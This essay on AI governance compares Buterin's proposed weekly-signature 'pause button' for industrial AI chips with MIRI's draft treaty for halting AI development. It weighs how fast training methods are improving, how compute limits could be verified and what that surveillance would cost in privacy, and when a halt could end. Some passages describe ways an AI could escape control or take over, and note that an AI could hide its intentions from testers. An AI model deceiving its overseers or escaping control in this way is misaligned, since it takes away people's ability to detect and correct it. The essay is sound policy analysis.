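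Liability lets people build and publish without permission, so it should appeal to defenders of a right to compute. But it works badly for very large disasters, because a company can lose only what it has, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. If it expects to earn more than that, it still has a financial reason to go ahead.

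### A weekly signature for industrial AI chips

If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He mentions registering AI hardware and verifying its location as possible methods, but describes a more advanced one:

1. Manufacturers put a small security chip into industrial AI hardware, and leave consumer devices alone.
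2. Once a week, the hardware needs three digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. They come from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. If any of the three is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so a signature that keeps one data centre running keeps them all running.

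Because of the last step, the signers could not shut down a rival company or a dissident's server while sparing their friends, or quietly exempt an army whose data centres used the chips. Buterin contrasts this with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. If limits are necessary, Buterin wants them to apply equally to everyone.

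He expects the weekly check to be so annoying that people would resist extending it to home computers. I doubt that resistance would offer much protection, since many phones and games already go online far more often than once a week. Hanson's argument about regulators expanding their reach also applies.

The switch would also take years to become effective, because chips without it would keep working. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new industrial chips contain the switch. After one year, half of the computing power would still lack it, and after two years a quarter. The signers could cut 90% of computing power after about three years and four months, and 99% after more than six and a half years. If superintelligence were five years away, governments would have to start within about 20 months to be able to make even the smaller cut in time.

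The effect of the cut would depend on who held the remaining computing power. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s. A 99% cut would leave 200,000, which at a third of full speed could repeat GPT-4's training in three or four days. If those chips were spread across millions of homes, nobody could easily combine them. If one government had hidden them in a single data centre, it could gain a large lead over everyone else. Buterin suggests random inspections to check the hardware, but MIRI's work on finding hidden clusters would matter too.

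### Which liberties the switch would spare

| Liberty | Buterin's switch | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Inspectors check that hardware contains the switch, and need not know what it is computing | Inspectors may examine training code, data and the jobs that chips run |
| Use of one's own computer | Home computers stay outside the scheme, but owners of industrial AI hardware can't use it during a pause | People can keep small numbers of AI chips, and must put larger clusters under supervision |
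| Research and publishing | No ban, though few researchers could run large experiments during a pause | Bans or supervision for restricted research |
| Self-government | Any one of three international bodies could stop industrial AI hardware in every country | The United States and China hold vetoes, and members may attack countries that refuse |

Buterin's scheme would let the doctoral student publish the cheaper training method and the student with a gaming computer finish her animation. Hardly anyone would notice the switch until someone used it.

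During a pause, however, Buterin's scheme would be harsher than MIRI's in one respect. MIRI would let people keep using existing models, but Buterin's switch would apply equally to chips training new models and chips running old ones. A hospital that used AI in a data centre to read its scans would probably lose the service. Governments couldn't exempt it, because a signature that restarted the hospital's chips would restart all the others.

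The voting rule also lets any one of the three bodies stop the chips, because all three must agree to keep them running. This makes a pause easy to start in an emergency, but a captured or corrupt body could threaten to shut down much of the world economy unless it got what it wanted. Requiring only two of the three signatures would weaken that threat, but then two bodies would have to agree before a pause could begin.

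### Buterin's answer to Sanders

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres because he thought billionaires were developing AI without democratic control. Buterin replied on X that limits on large sites could harm smaller, decentralised ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025). Stocktwits' report of the same title describes his proposal that policymakers and engineers focus on a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks became more acute.

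Sanders went ahead on 25 March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop new data centres in the United States until national safeguards protected workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). The press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also calls the bill a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

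Buterin's tool fits that last purpose better, because a national moratorium does little to stop AI development. The switch would let construction continue but make it possible to stop the new chips. It would do nothing about electricity bills or lost jobs, which also concern Sanders. Congress could combine the two ideas by allowing new data centres only if their chips had the switch. That would help to solve the problem of chips that lack it, at least in one country.

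### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Guillaume Verdon objects to Buterin from the other side. He founded the computing company Extropic and, under the name Beff Jezos, helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The two debated on a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), released the day Sanders announced his bill. The venture-capital firm behind the show republished it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

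The organisers sum up e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". Its supporters see civilisation as a physical process that grows by capturing more energy, and expect societies that hold back to lose ground to those that don't. They therefore oppose deliberately slowing down, and doubt that anyone can steer the process. They also fear that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. They want open competition among many AI systems, so that none becomes dominant.

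Buterin shares the fear of concentrated power, but has two good answers to the rest. First, people have steered technology before. The Montreal Protocol is helping the ozone layer recover, and decades of deliberate public and private investment made solar panels cheap. Second, he doubts that competition alone keeps power spread out. The program Prysm once ran more than 70% of the computers that validate Ethereum's transactions, and its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. He expects the problem to be worse with AI, since the strongest system might improve itself and pull away from its rivals.

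Buterin is closer to Verdon than to MIRI on whether a slowdown can last. He writes that in a world without totalitarian control, whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead, so strategies of slowing down "cannot work forever". He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

In an earlier debate, with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, Verdon agreed that institutions needed to improve but thought it was far too early to act on AI. That was a more reasonable position before the attack on Hugging Face. Verdon could still argue that ordinary security measures dealt with it.

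### Can defence keep up with attack?

Defending against a terrorist who releases one virus in one airport could require filtering the air in nearly every building. Defence may therefore cost vastly more than attack, but it can still be worth buying. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, while filters for the whole world cost $1 trillion and would prevent a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The filters are worth buying if the chance of the pandemic without them is above 10%. The low cost of an attack matters mainly because more people can then attempt one.

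The difficulty is greater when no defence works, however much is spent on it. Buterin accepts that nuclear weapons favour the attacker. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so local supplies could save many people, but they would not save those in a bombed city. If AI helped people invent something like Bostrom's easy nukes, d/acc would offer no good defence.

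Computer security is more promising. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, while adding almost no work for the defender. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to go through every 128-bit key. Attackers get around encryption by tricking people or exploiting mistakes in software. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, can remove many of the software mistakes, and AI makes such proofs easier to write. But hospitals and power stations run old software that their owners can't replace quickly, and attackers can use AI to search it for weaknesses in the meantime.

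Timing is a harder problem for Buterin. He points out that later technology has often repaired the damage done by earlier technology, as with city smog. Londoners breathed dirtier air in the late nineteenth century than during the Great Smog of 1952, so that repair took generations. It was possible because the harm was visible and left most people alive to fix it. A superintelligence that escaped human control might not leave time to repair the damage.

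Buterin proposes defences against three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. An AI much more capable than humans might find a fourth, or might earn money and buy influence legally. He admitted in 2023 that people using tools by hand could not compete with a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. In the long term, he proposes joining human minds more closely to AI, at first through better tools and later through brain-computer interfaces. Defences against today's threats would therefore only provide time for a much more speculative project, which has its own dangers to liberty because the interfaces could read and alter people's thoughts.

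Defensive work is also hard to fund. Clean air and secure free software benefit even people who don't pay for them, so companies have little reason to supply enough. Buterin has helped fund such work and designed new ways to pay for it, but this funding would have to grow enormously to keep pace with the companies building frontier AI.

Supporters of a halt can want these defences too. MIRI's draft would allow specialised AI for vaccines and would not stop anyone from installing air filters. Anyone who thinks the defences will work but arrive late has a reason to slow down AI while others build them.

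### Could two years do the work of decades?

Buterin calls both liability and the switch "temporary stopgaps". His rule of thumb is that anything possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop five years later. Hanson says the price of AI answers has fallen about tenfold a year. If training costs fell that fast, the $250 million of chips behind GPT-4 would cost $2,500 after five years. At threefold a year, the low end of Hanson's range, they would still cost about $1 million. A switch that exempts home computers could do little once those computers were able to run dangerous training.

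The scheme also leaves research unrestricted, so methods would keep improving during the pause. If these improvements cut the computing needed for a given task threefold each year, each chip could do the work of nine by the end of a two-year pause, and all the chips would come back at once. In 2023, critics feared that short pauses would create this kind of overhang. MIRI wants to restrict research partly to prevent it.

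Buterin's best argument is that the time would be unusually productive. He suggests that a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency, and how much the pause could achieve depends heavily on whether he is right. Suppose that making superintelligence safe would take between one and 100 years at the present pace, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one to ten years is as likely as ten to 100. A two-year pause at the present pace would be long enough about 15% of the time. If the emergency made people work ten times as effectively, the two years would count as 20, and the chance would rise to 65%. At Buterin's rate of a hundred to one, the pause would always be long enough. By comparison, a 30-year halt at the present pace would be long enough about 74% of the time.

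Governments could plausibly speed up some preparations tenfold, such as fitting filters, repairing software and stockpiling vaccines, because these mostly take money and labour. But researchers trying to align a superintelligence also need chips to test their ideas. The all-or-nothing design would take away safety researchers' chips along with everyone else's, leaving them with whatever consumer hardware they could find.

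The signers would also have to recognise the right moment. Buterin imagines them acting when near-superintelligent AI starts doing things that risk catastrophic damage, but an AI that hid its intentions might give no such sign. Stopping most of the world's AI for a year would also be a drastic response to a medium-sized warning such as the Hugging Face attack, which a few companies could address by pausing their own work. One body could impose that stop, but if it acted on a false alarm, governments might remove the switch before a real emergency.

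Nothing in the chips would end a pause after two years. The signers could keep declining to sign each week, so the switch could in principle enforce a halt of any length. The switch would become less effective over time as secret factories made chips without it and home computers improved. A government that expected alignment to take decades could still use it to gain time to negotiate a treaty. But to last, that treaty would have to restrict research and reach smaller machines, the two things Buterin designed his scheme to avoid.

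## How far surveillance would have to reach as AI gets cheaper

The less computing a dangerous AI needs, the more people governments would have to watch to enforce a halt. At present the amount needed is so large that governments could look for data centres and ignore homes. But it keeps falling, and nobody knows how fast. Buterin could accept this because he designed his switch for a pause of a year or two. A halt that might last decades would require governments to keep lowering the limits on computing, or to stop the research that reduces the amount AI needs.

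### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations instead. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so the faster methods improve, the sooner any fixed limit becomes too loose.

Under MIRI's draft, the 16 H100s that anyone could keep without supervision would need about two years, or 731 days, to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After five years it has fallen by 3^5, or 243 times, and the same sixteen chips need

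731 ÷ 243 ≈ 3 days.

A single H100 would need 48 days instead of 32 years. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Total fall after five years | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time | 2 years | 32 years |
| 2.1 times | 41 times | 18 days | 9 months |
| 3 times | 243 times | 3 days | 48 days |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 2 hours | 36 hours |
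| 10 times | 100,000 times | 11 minutes | 3 hours |

A home computer with a third to a tenth of an H100's capacity would take five to sixteen months at the threefold rate, and about five days to two weeks at the sixfold rate. These figures overstate what small machines can do, since a large model may not fit in one chip's memory.

Such a run would produce a model roughly as good as one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is a little less than DeepSeek-V3 took. Scher and colleagues chose the ceiling because they expected models of that size to be safe, so the table doesn't show how soon somebody could build superintelligence at home. That depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes today, which nobody knows. If it takes 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling, then at the threefold rate a dangerous run would fit under the ceiling after a little more than six years, and sixteen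 chips could finish it in a month after about nine years. At the sixfold rate, the waits would be about four years and five and a half years.

The draft counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so if new chips were four times as fast as an H100, people could keep only four of them. But faster chips would make the same capacity cheaper, smaller and easier to hide, because they use less electricity for the same work. Home computers would also become more powerful. If their speed doubled every two years, one with a third of an H100's capacity would match an H100 in about three years, and one with a tenth in under seven. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient AI chips. Its notes add that the rules might have to cover research on consumer hardware that is good at training AI, which could affect companies that make graphics cards for games.

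### How fast the requirement is falling

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing. For this they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family, Meta used the same training recipe at different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. The best models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. The compute needed for a fixed capability was therefore falling each year by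 a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The least reliable number is the 0.168, which is based on four models in each family. The estimated yearly fall is fourfold using the LLaMA 2 models alone and twentyfold using the LLaMA 3.1 models. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50. The same team estimated a fall of about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, using the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models.

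MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. For each level, it draws a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median line shows a sixteenfold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement shows a sixtyfold fall. The paper forecasts a fall of about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

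These figures describe catching up, meaning how quickly developers can cheaply match a level already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. During a halt, people could still copy from the models in use, so small machines might approach today's frontier quickly. Going beyond the frontier would be harder without a stronger model to copy from. Since a halt is mainly meant to prevent models more capable than any that exist, the catch-up figures probably overstate how fast the danger would move to small machines.

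Epoch AI's review of published estimates gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though that guess is loosely held. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, so some of the trend lines rest on a handful of models, and one implies a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Developers may also tune their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The estimates could also be too low, because they mostly miss improvements in post-training, where much recent progress has happened.

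One direct comparison in the review suggests that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls more slowly, by a factor of two to five each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad knowledge test. A factor below 2 or above 20 would be surprising, but that range is too wide to tell whether a limit will last three years or ten.

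### Whether small machines share in the progress

All the arithmetic so far assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption and say they lack the data to test it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier estimate that AI methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period and measured how much compute each saved. Even after adding published estimates for the inventions they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

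They think much of the missing gain appears only in larger runs. They found the transformer 8 times more efficient than the LSTM, the network design it replaced, at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Extending that trend to the typical training runs of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, would make early transformers 352 times more efficient. The switch to the transformer, together with a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, accounts for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

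At the smallest scales, they estimate, methods may have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, more slowly than chips did. This gives little support to either critics or supporters of MIRI, because the scale in question is 10^16 FLOP, which sixteen H100s get through in under a second. At 10^22 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's draft would require people to report a run, the reconstruction gives 2.1-fold a year. That is the lowest rate in the table above, but it still cuts the two years to 18 days.

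The findings also help supporters of a halt, because much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, which a ceiling on compute would stop. Gundlach and colleagues write that limits on computing, including legal ones, may substantially slow the improvement of methods. Researchers might fail to notice a great invention because it would look ordinary in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which similarly concluded that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, a ceiling on compute would prevent some of the research that a ban is meant to stop, and governments could make the ban narrower.

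How much narrower is hard to say. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the team extrapolated the trend by several orders of magnitude to the sizes that matter. The experiments also didn't cover better training data or reasoning models. Epoch AI's review suggests that better data probably explains much of the progress, partly because models improved over the previous year while training compute hardly grew.

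Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a compute limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long limit might lead researchers to develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Companies with a hundred thousand chips have had little reason to work on this, but under a halt it would be the only way to build a more capable model.

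### Lowering the line or stopping the research

If methods keep improving threefold a year, authorities would have to cut the largest cluster they leave unsupervised to a third of its size each year to keep the same control over capabilities. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. It would reach the stronger home computers after about three and a half years and the weaker ones about a year later. At the sixfold rate, it would reach both in two to three years.

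Governments would then have to check what people do on their own machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that, effective or not, "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". These objections are their main reason for restricting research.

By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once. Inspectors could see steady progress coming and adjust the limits, but an invention like that might leave them no time to do so. Another approach to AI might also need far fewer chips than today's methods.

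Choosing between a ban on AI research and monitoring of home computers is partly a choice about who loses which freedom. Once anyone can use a cheaper method of training AI, officials will sooner or later have a reason to check what home computers are doing. Forbidding researchers to publish such methods would let people go on using their computers unobserved. The ban would fall heavily on thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, while monitoring would fall more lightly on billions of people. Someone who cares most about privacy could reasonably prefer the ban, but someone who thinks free inquiry protects every other freedom might reject both and so oppose the halt.

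The research ban would also have to work very well. A home computer with a third of an H100 has one forty-eighth of the capacity of the largest unsupervised cluster. For it to stay outside the rules for 30 years without allowing more capable AI, methods could improve by no more than 14% a year (the thirtieth root of 48 is 1.14). Even the slow estimate for runs of 10^22 FLOP is 110% a year. For a ten-year halt, the limit would be 47% a year. If the ban only halved the pace of research, people would lose the freedom to publish, and home computers would still come under the rules some years later, so people would lose their privacy as well.

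This estimate is too strict if the starting limits leave a lot of room. Governments would not need to control harmless capabilities as tightly, so they could leave the limits unchanged and let people train better and better models on home computers until something looked dangerous. Under the draft, inspectors would supervise medium-sized training runs and could see how far methods had advanced despite the ban. But they would see only a trend, and might not recognise the dangerous level until a model had passed it.

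The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that a ban on publishing certain research would deter nearly all the scientists who might do it, because most people don't want to break the law. It cites the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists voluntarily gave up some experiments with altered DNA. A few researchers would carry on, but more slowly, without funding or reputable colleagues. This seems right about universities and listed companies, but it is less convincing about governments, which can fund secret research and shelter the people who do it. The page also says that leaders would have to believe superintelligence would kill them too.

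### What inspectors could check without reading people's data

Verification does not require an official to look at everything a computer does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, draws on published work and 18 expert interviews to describe six ways for states to check each other's large AI projects while protecting models, data and code. Each could in principle catch cheating on its own. In the table, the privacy column is an inference from what each method observes, and the rest comes from the paper.

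| Method | What it observes | What it could reveal about people | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A record of what each chip did | Little if the analysis stays sealed, a great deal if it leaks | Unsolved technical problems; some older chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data that the chips exchange | The same | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
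| Power meters and similar sensors, with checks on declared jobs | Electricity use, and whether a declared job gives the same result again | Almost nothing from the meter, more from repeating jobs | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate computers that all sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | What employees choose to report | Conduct of colleagues | Nearly ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | What employees answer | Work history, and more if interviewers use lie detection | Simple and familiar, with uncertain results |
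| National intelligence agencies | Intercepted signals, hacked systems, informants | Potentially anything | Already in use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Methods that monitor only machines need years of work, so a halt that began tomorrow would rely on monitoring people through spies, informers and interviews, and on inspectors walking around data centres. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with adequate built-in controls would take two to five years to develop, and they guess that fitting such controls to existing chips would take another one or two. In May 2026, MIRI was still surveying data centres' side channels (unintended routes by which information leaks) and possible defences. A government that would want any halt to be mild could fund this work now, before deciding whether to support one.

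Some cheap checks reveal very little about people. For example, an inspector can confirm that a chip is switched off without learning anything about its owner. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 23,000 seals in place around the world. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, so inspectors don't need to watch the people who work near it. Inspectors could also seal AI hardware, but only when it was idle or its wiring had to stay unchanged.

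Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. To limit these risks, they would have several parties approve any enforcement action and would look only at projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is at least a hundred times lower. A university with 24 H100s would fall under MIRI's rules, but Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much larger projects.

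Privacy-preserving monitoring methods wouldn't work in a home. A gaming computer usually has one graphics chip, so there are no cables between chips to tap, and there are no staff to interview. Its electricity use reveals little, because training a model draws power much as playing a demanding game for a long time does. To tell the two apart, officials would have to visit the house or use software that could see every program on the machine, including those that hold the owner's letters and photographs. If the monitoring threshold fell far enough to include home computers, officials would monitor many more people and learn more about each of them.

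### When existing models can do the research

So far the danger has come from training new models, but an existing model could also help people break a halt by doing the restricted research for them.

Inspectors can recognise a large training run from outside because thousands of chips run together for weeks and exchange data very quickly. Using a model involves many short, separate jobs, and the chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is drafting a complaint to a landlord or designing a cheaper way to train its successor. Inspectors can't distinguish these uses with a power meter or a limit on cable speeds, so a person or program has to read the request and the answer.

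If a doctoral student asks a chatbot why her code wastes memory, the code might belong to a model of how proteins fold, which is allowed, or to a banned training method. To tell which, a checker would need to see the code and probably the earlier conversation. AI companies already scan requests for attempts to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough this is. Screening requests for help with machine-learning code would probably be harder, because they are more common and less distinctive than requests about biological weapons.

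False alarms would be a serious problem. If people made 100 million requests a day for help with code, and 1,000 of them concerned banned research, a filter that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would produce 990 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Officials who followed up every alarm would read the private work of about a hundred innocent people for each offender. Baker and colleagues' sealed analysis could keep unflagged requests private, but somebody would still have to read the flagged ones.

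MIRI's draft mostly avoids this by assuming that existing models are too weak to do much restricted research. Amodei's remark that AI now helps to build its successors weakens that assumption but doesn't refute it, because AI helping engineers at a company with a vast number of chips doesn't show that a few people with sixteen chips could make progress. Scher and colleagues admit that checking how people use models might become impossible if companies kept improving them for a long time before a halt.

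A halt would be harder to enforce if AI can improve AI without more computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI systems improve the methods behind AI, and the better systems improve those methods faster. If such a loop is possible, limits on hardware would no longer hold AI back, and safeguards that had been adequate could quickly fail.

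Economists measure the loop by its returns to research, which equal 1 if doubling all the research ever done also doubles the efficiency of the methods. Above 1 the loop speeds up, and below 1 it fades out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI's review explains why they might be wrong in either direction. Several assume threefold yearly progress, and a tenfold rate would raise the estimate. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower it. The review's author leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold the loop back, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would make methods 100,000 times more efficient in a single year. Under MIRI's draft, that would shrink a two-year run on sixteen chips to 11 minutes within a year of the loop starting, and no inspectorate could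 adjust in time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a simple model in which AI self-improvement stalls because better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in methods would achieve little until developers had more chips. In that case, a halt that froze the number of chips would hold even if AI did the research. But the paper also allows that an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might find methods suited to that hardware.

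The rules would also have to reach the places where people run these models. Most people use AI through a company's data centre, where the company could refuse to help with restricted research or report the customers who asked for it. Customers would lose some privacy, but a government would need to supervise only a few dozen firms. People can also download some models and run them on their own equipment, where no company could refuse or report their requests. The draft would cap further training of these models at 10^23 FLOP, a limit that sixteen unsupervised H100s could reach in 73 days.

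If one of these downloadable models could do restricted research, authorities would have to watch every machine able to run it, even if training methods had not improved since the halt began.

Where only companies hold the models, governments could switch off the strongest ones and leave the weaker ones running, instead of reading people's requests. Users would lose a useful service but keep their privacy, which many would think a fair exchange. The earlier a halt began, the less users would have to give up.

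*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly says that plans for a later halt exist but would be harder to carry out, restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail. Supporters treat this as a reason to hurry, and if the danger is as large as they believe, they are right to. Critics can use the same concession to argue that if somebody has already released a model that can improve training methods with only a few chips for testing, a halt that monitors data centres but not homes is no longer possible, and supporters have to defend a more intrusive one.

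## Whether the powers would stay limited and come to an end

People might accept ten years of inspectors, research bans and limits on their computers if they trusted governments to end them afterwards. MIRI's draft treaty leaves open how that would happen. In the past, some government powers have ended on time and others have outlasted their purpose.

### Conditions for lifting a halt

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that governments might lift it when:

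- alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field;
- experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls keep people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems;
- a cautious global AI project exists, under international monitoring.

World leaders might also want answers to unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states before lifting the halt. Each extra condition makes the halt harder to end. If the world had an 80% chance of meeting any one condition within 20 years, independently of the others, it would have a 41% chance (0.8^4) of meeting the original four. Adding these three would lower the chance to 21%. Success on one condition would probably help with the others, so the real chances should be higher, but each added condition would still lower them.

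The conditions appear in the paper's main text, which leaves the details open to debate. The treaty's article on duration makes the agreement last indefinitely and does not mention the conditions. The Executive Council would invite every member country to a review conference every three years, but the conference could not end the halt. That would take an amendment, which needs only the agreement of the United States and China. Other countries could neither end the halt themselves nor stop those two from ending it.

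Unlike MIRI's list, the 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute also requires strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to write an ending. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early. Finke therefore compared possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute, and some of the results are below.

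| Condition | How well it reflects the real risk | How easily countries could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Easily | Companies can prepare to race as soon as the limit ends |
| No serious AI incidents | Moderately | Easily | Stronger models may behave differently, and someone could cause incidents to prolong the halt |
| A joint global AI project | Moderately | Easily | A country whose membership is required could refuse to join |
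| Progress on safety and preparedness | Well | With some difficulty | Nobody has agreed on how to measure it |

The best measure of risk is the hardest to agree on. Companies would try to satisfy the wording of any condition for ending the halt, whether or not their systems were safe, and people who wanted to keep the halt would look for reasons to call the condition unmet.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This puts the burden on those who want to continue the agreement, whereas MIRI's draft puts it on those who want to end it.

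A halt with a fixed term could end too soon, though. If making superintelligence safe takes between one and 100 years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, five years would be enough about 35% of the time and seven years about 42%. Otherwise, the halt would expire while the danger remained, unless governments renewed it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that allows for decades in case the problem is hard.

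### Would governments extend a pause by default?

In the 2023 debate, one opponent of long pauses argued that a temporary moratorium would probably become indefinite whatever its supporters intended. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many people who fear AI worry that a system could hide its intentions even from someone examining it closely.
2. If so, no available test can prove that a new system is safe.
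3. A rule that companies must prove safety first would therefore keep them waiting for decades, perhaps centuries.
4. The compute overhang would grow in the meantime, so the longer governments waited, the more frightening it would be to stop waiting.
5. Other groups, such as workers who feared for their jobs, would find reasons of their own to defend the ban.

This critic estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

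The argument works best against a demand for proof. MIRI instead asks for a track record and expert agreement, which is closer to how regulators approve a new aircraft. But experts who believe that an AI can fake good behaviour will reasonably be slow to agree. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In an open public challenge, several people did so within five days.

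Relaxing the limits in steps would help, because governments could approve a model slightly stronger than the last one without proof that superintelligence was safe. They could raise the training ceiling tenfold, test the resulting models for a few years, and then decide on the next step. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits need changing. A cap on chip production would also make the jump smaller when the limits are relaxed. The remaining risk is that a model becomes dangerous suddenly, between one step and the next.

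The critic's historical examples are less persuasive than the logic. One is Germany, which shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then decided to close all its reactors. But Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had postponed the closures only months before the accident, so the moratorium mostly restored an older policy. The United States, by contrast, paused funding in 2014 for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause three years later.

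In another example, a moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1958 but lasted less than three years, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The 1963 treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is still in force, and hardly anyone feels less free because of it. A ban can last for generations without harming liberty if it covers only something few people want to do and can be enforced without watching people at home. So whether a halt's powers would grow matters as much as whether they would end.

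### Powers that outlasted their reasons

America's 1946 rule on nuclear secrets, which keeps information secret until officials decide to release it, has outlasted the Cold War. Congress loosened the law in 1954 to let private companies build reactors. The rule also survived the *Progressive* case of 1979, because the government dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper printed similar information.

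This history is strong evidence that a secrecy rule can become permanent. It is weaker evidence that such a rule will expand, since this one still covers nuclear matters and the government has rarely taken a publisher to court over it. A ban on AI research would affect many more people, because far more people write software than design nuclear weapons.

Use of the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 spread further. The act lets American agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions. Over the decades, agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography, according to Scher and colleagues.

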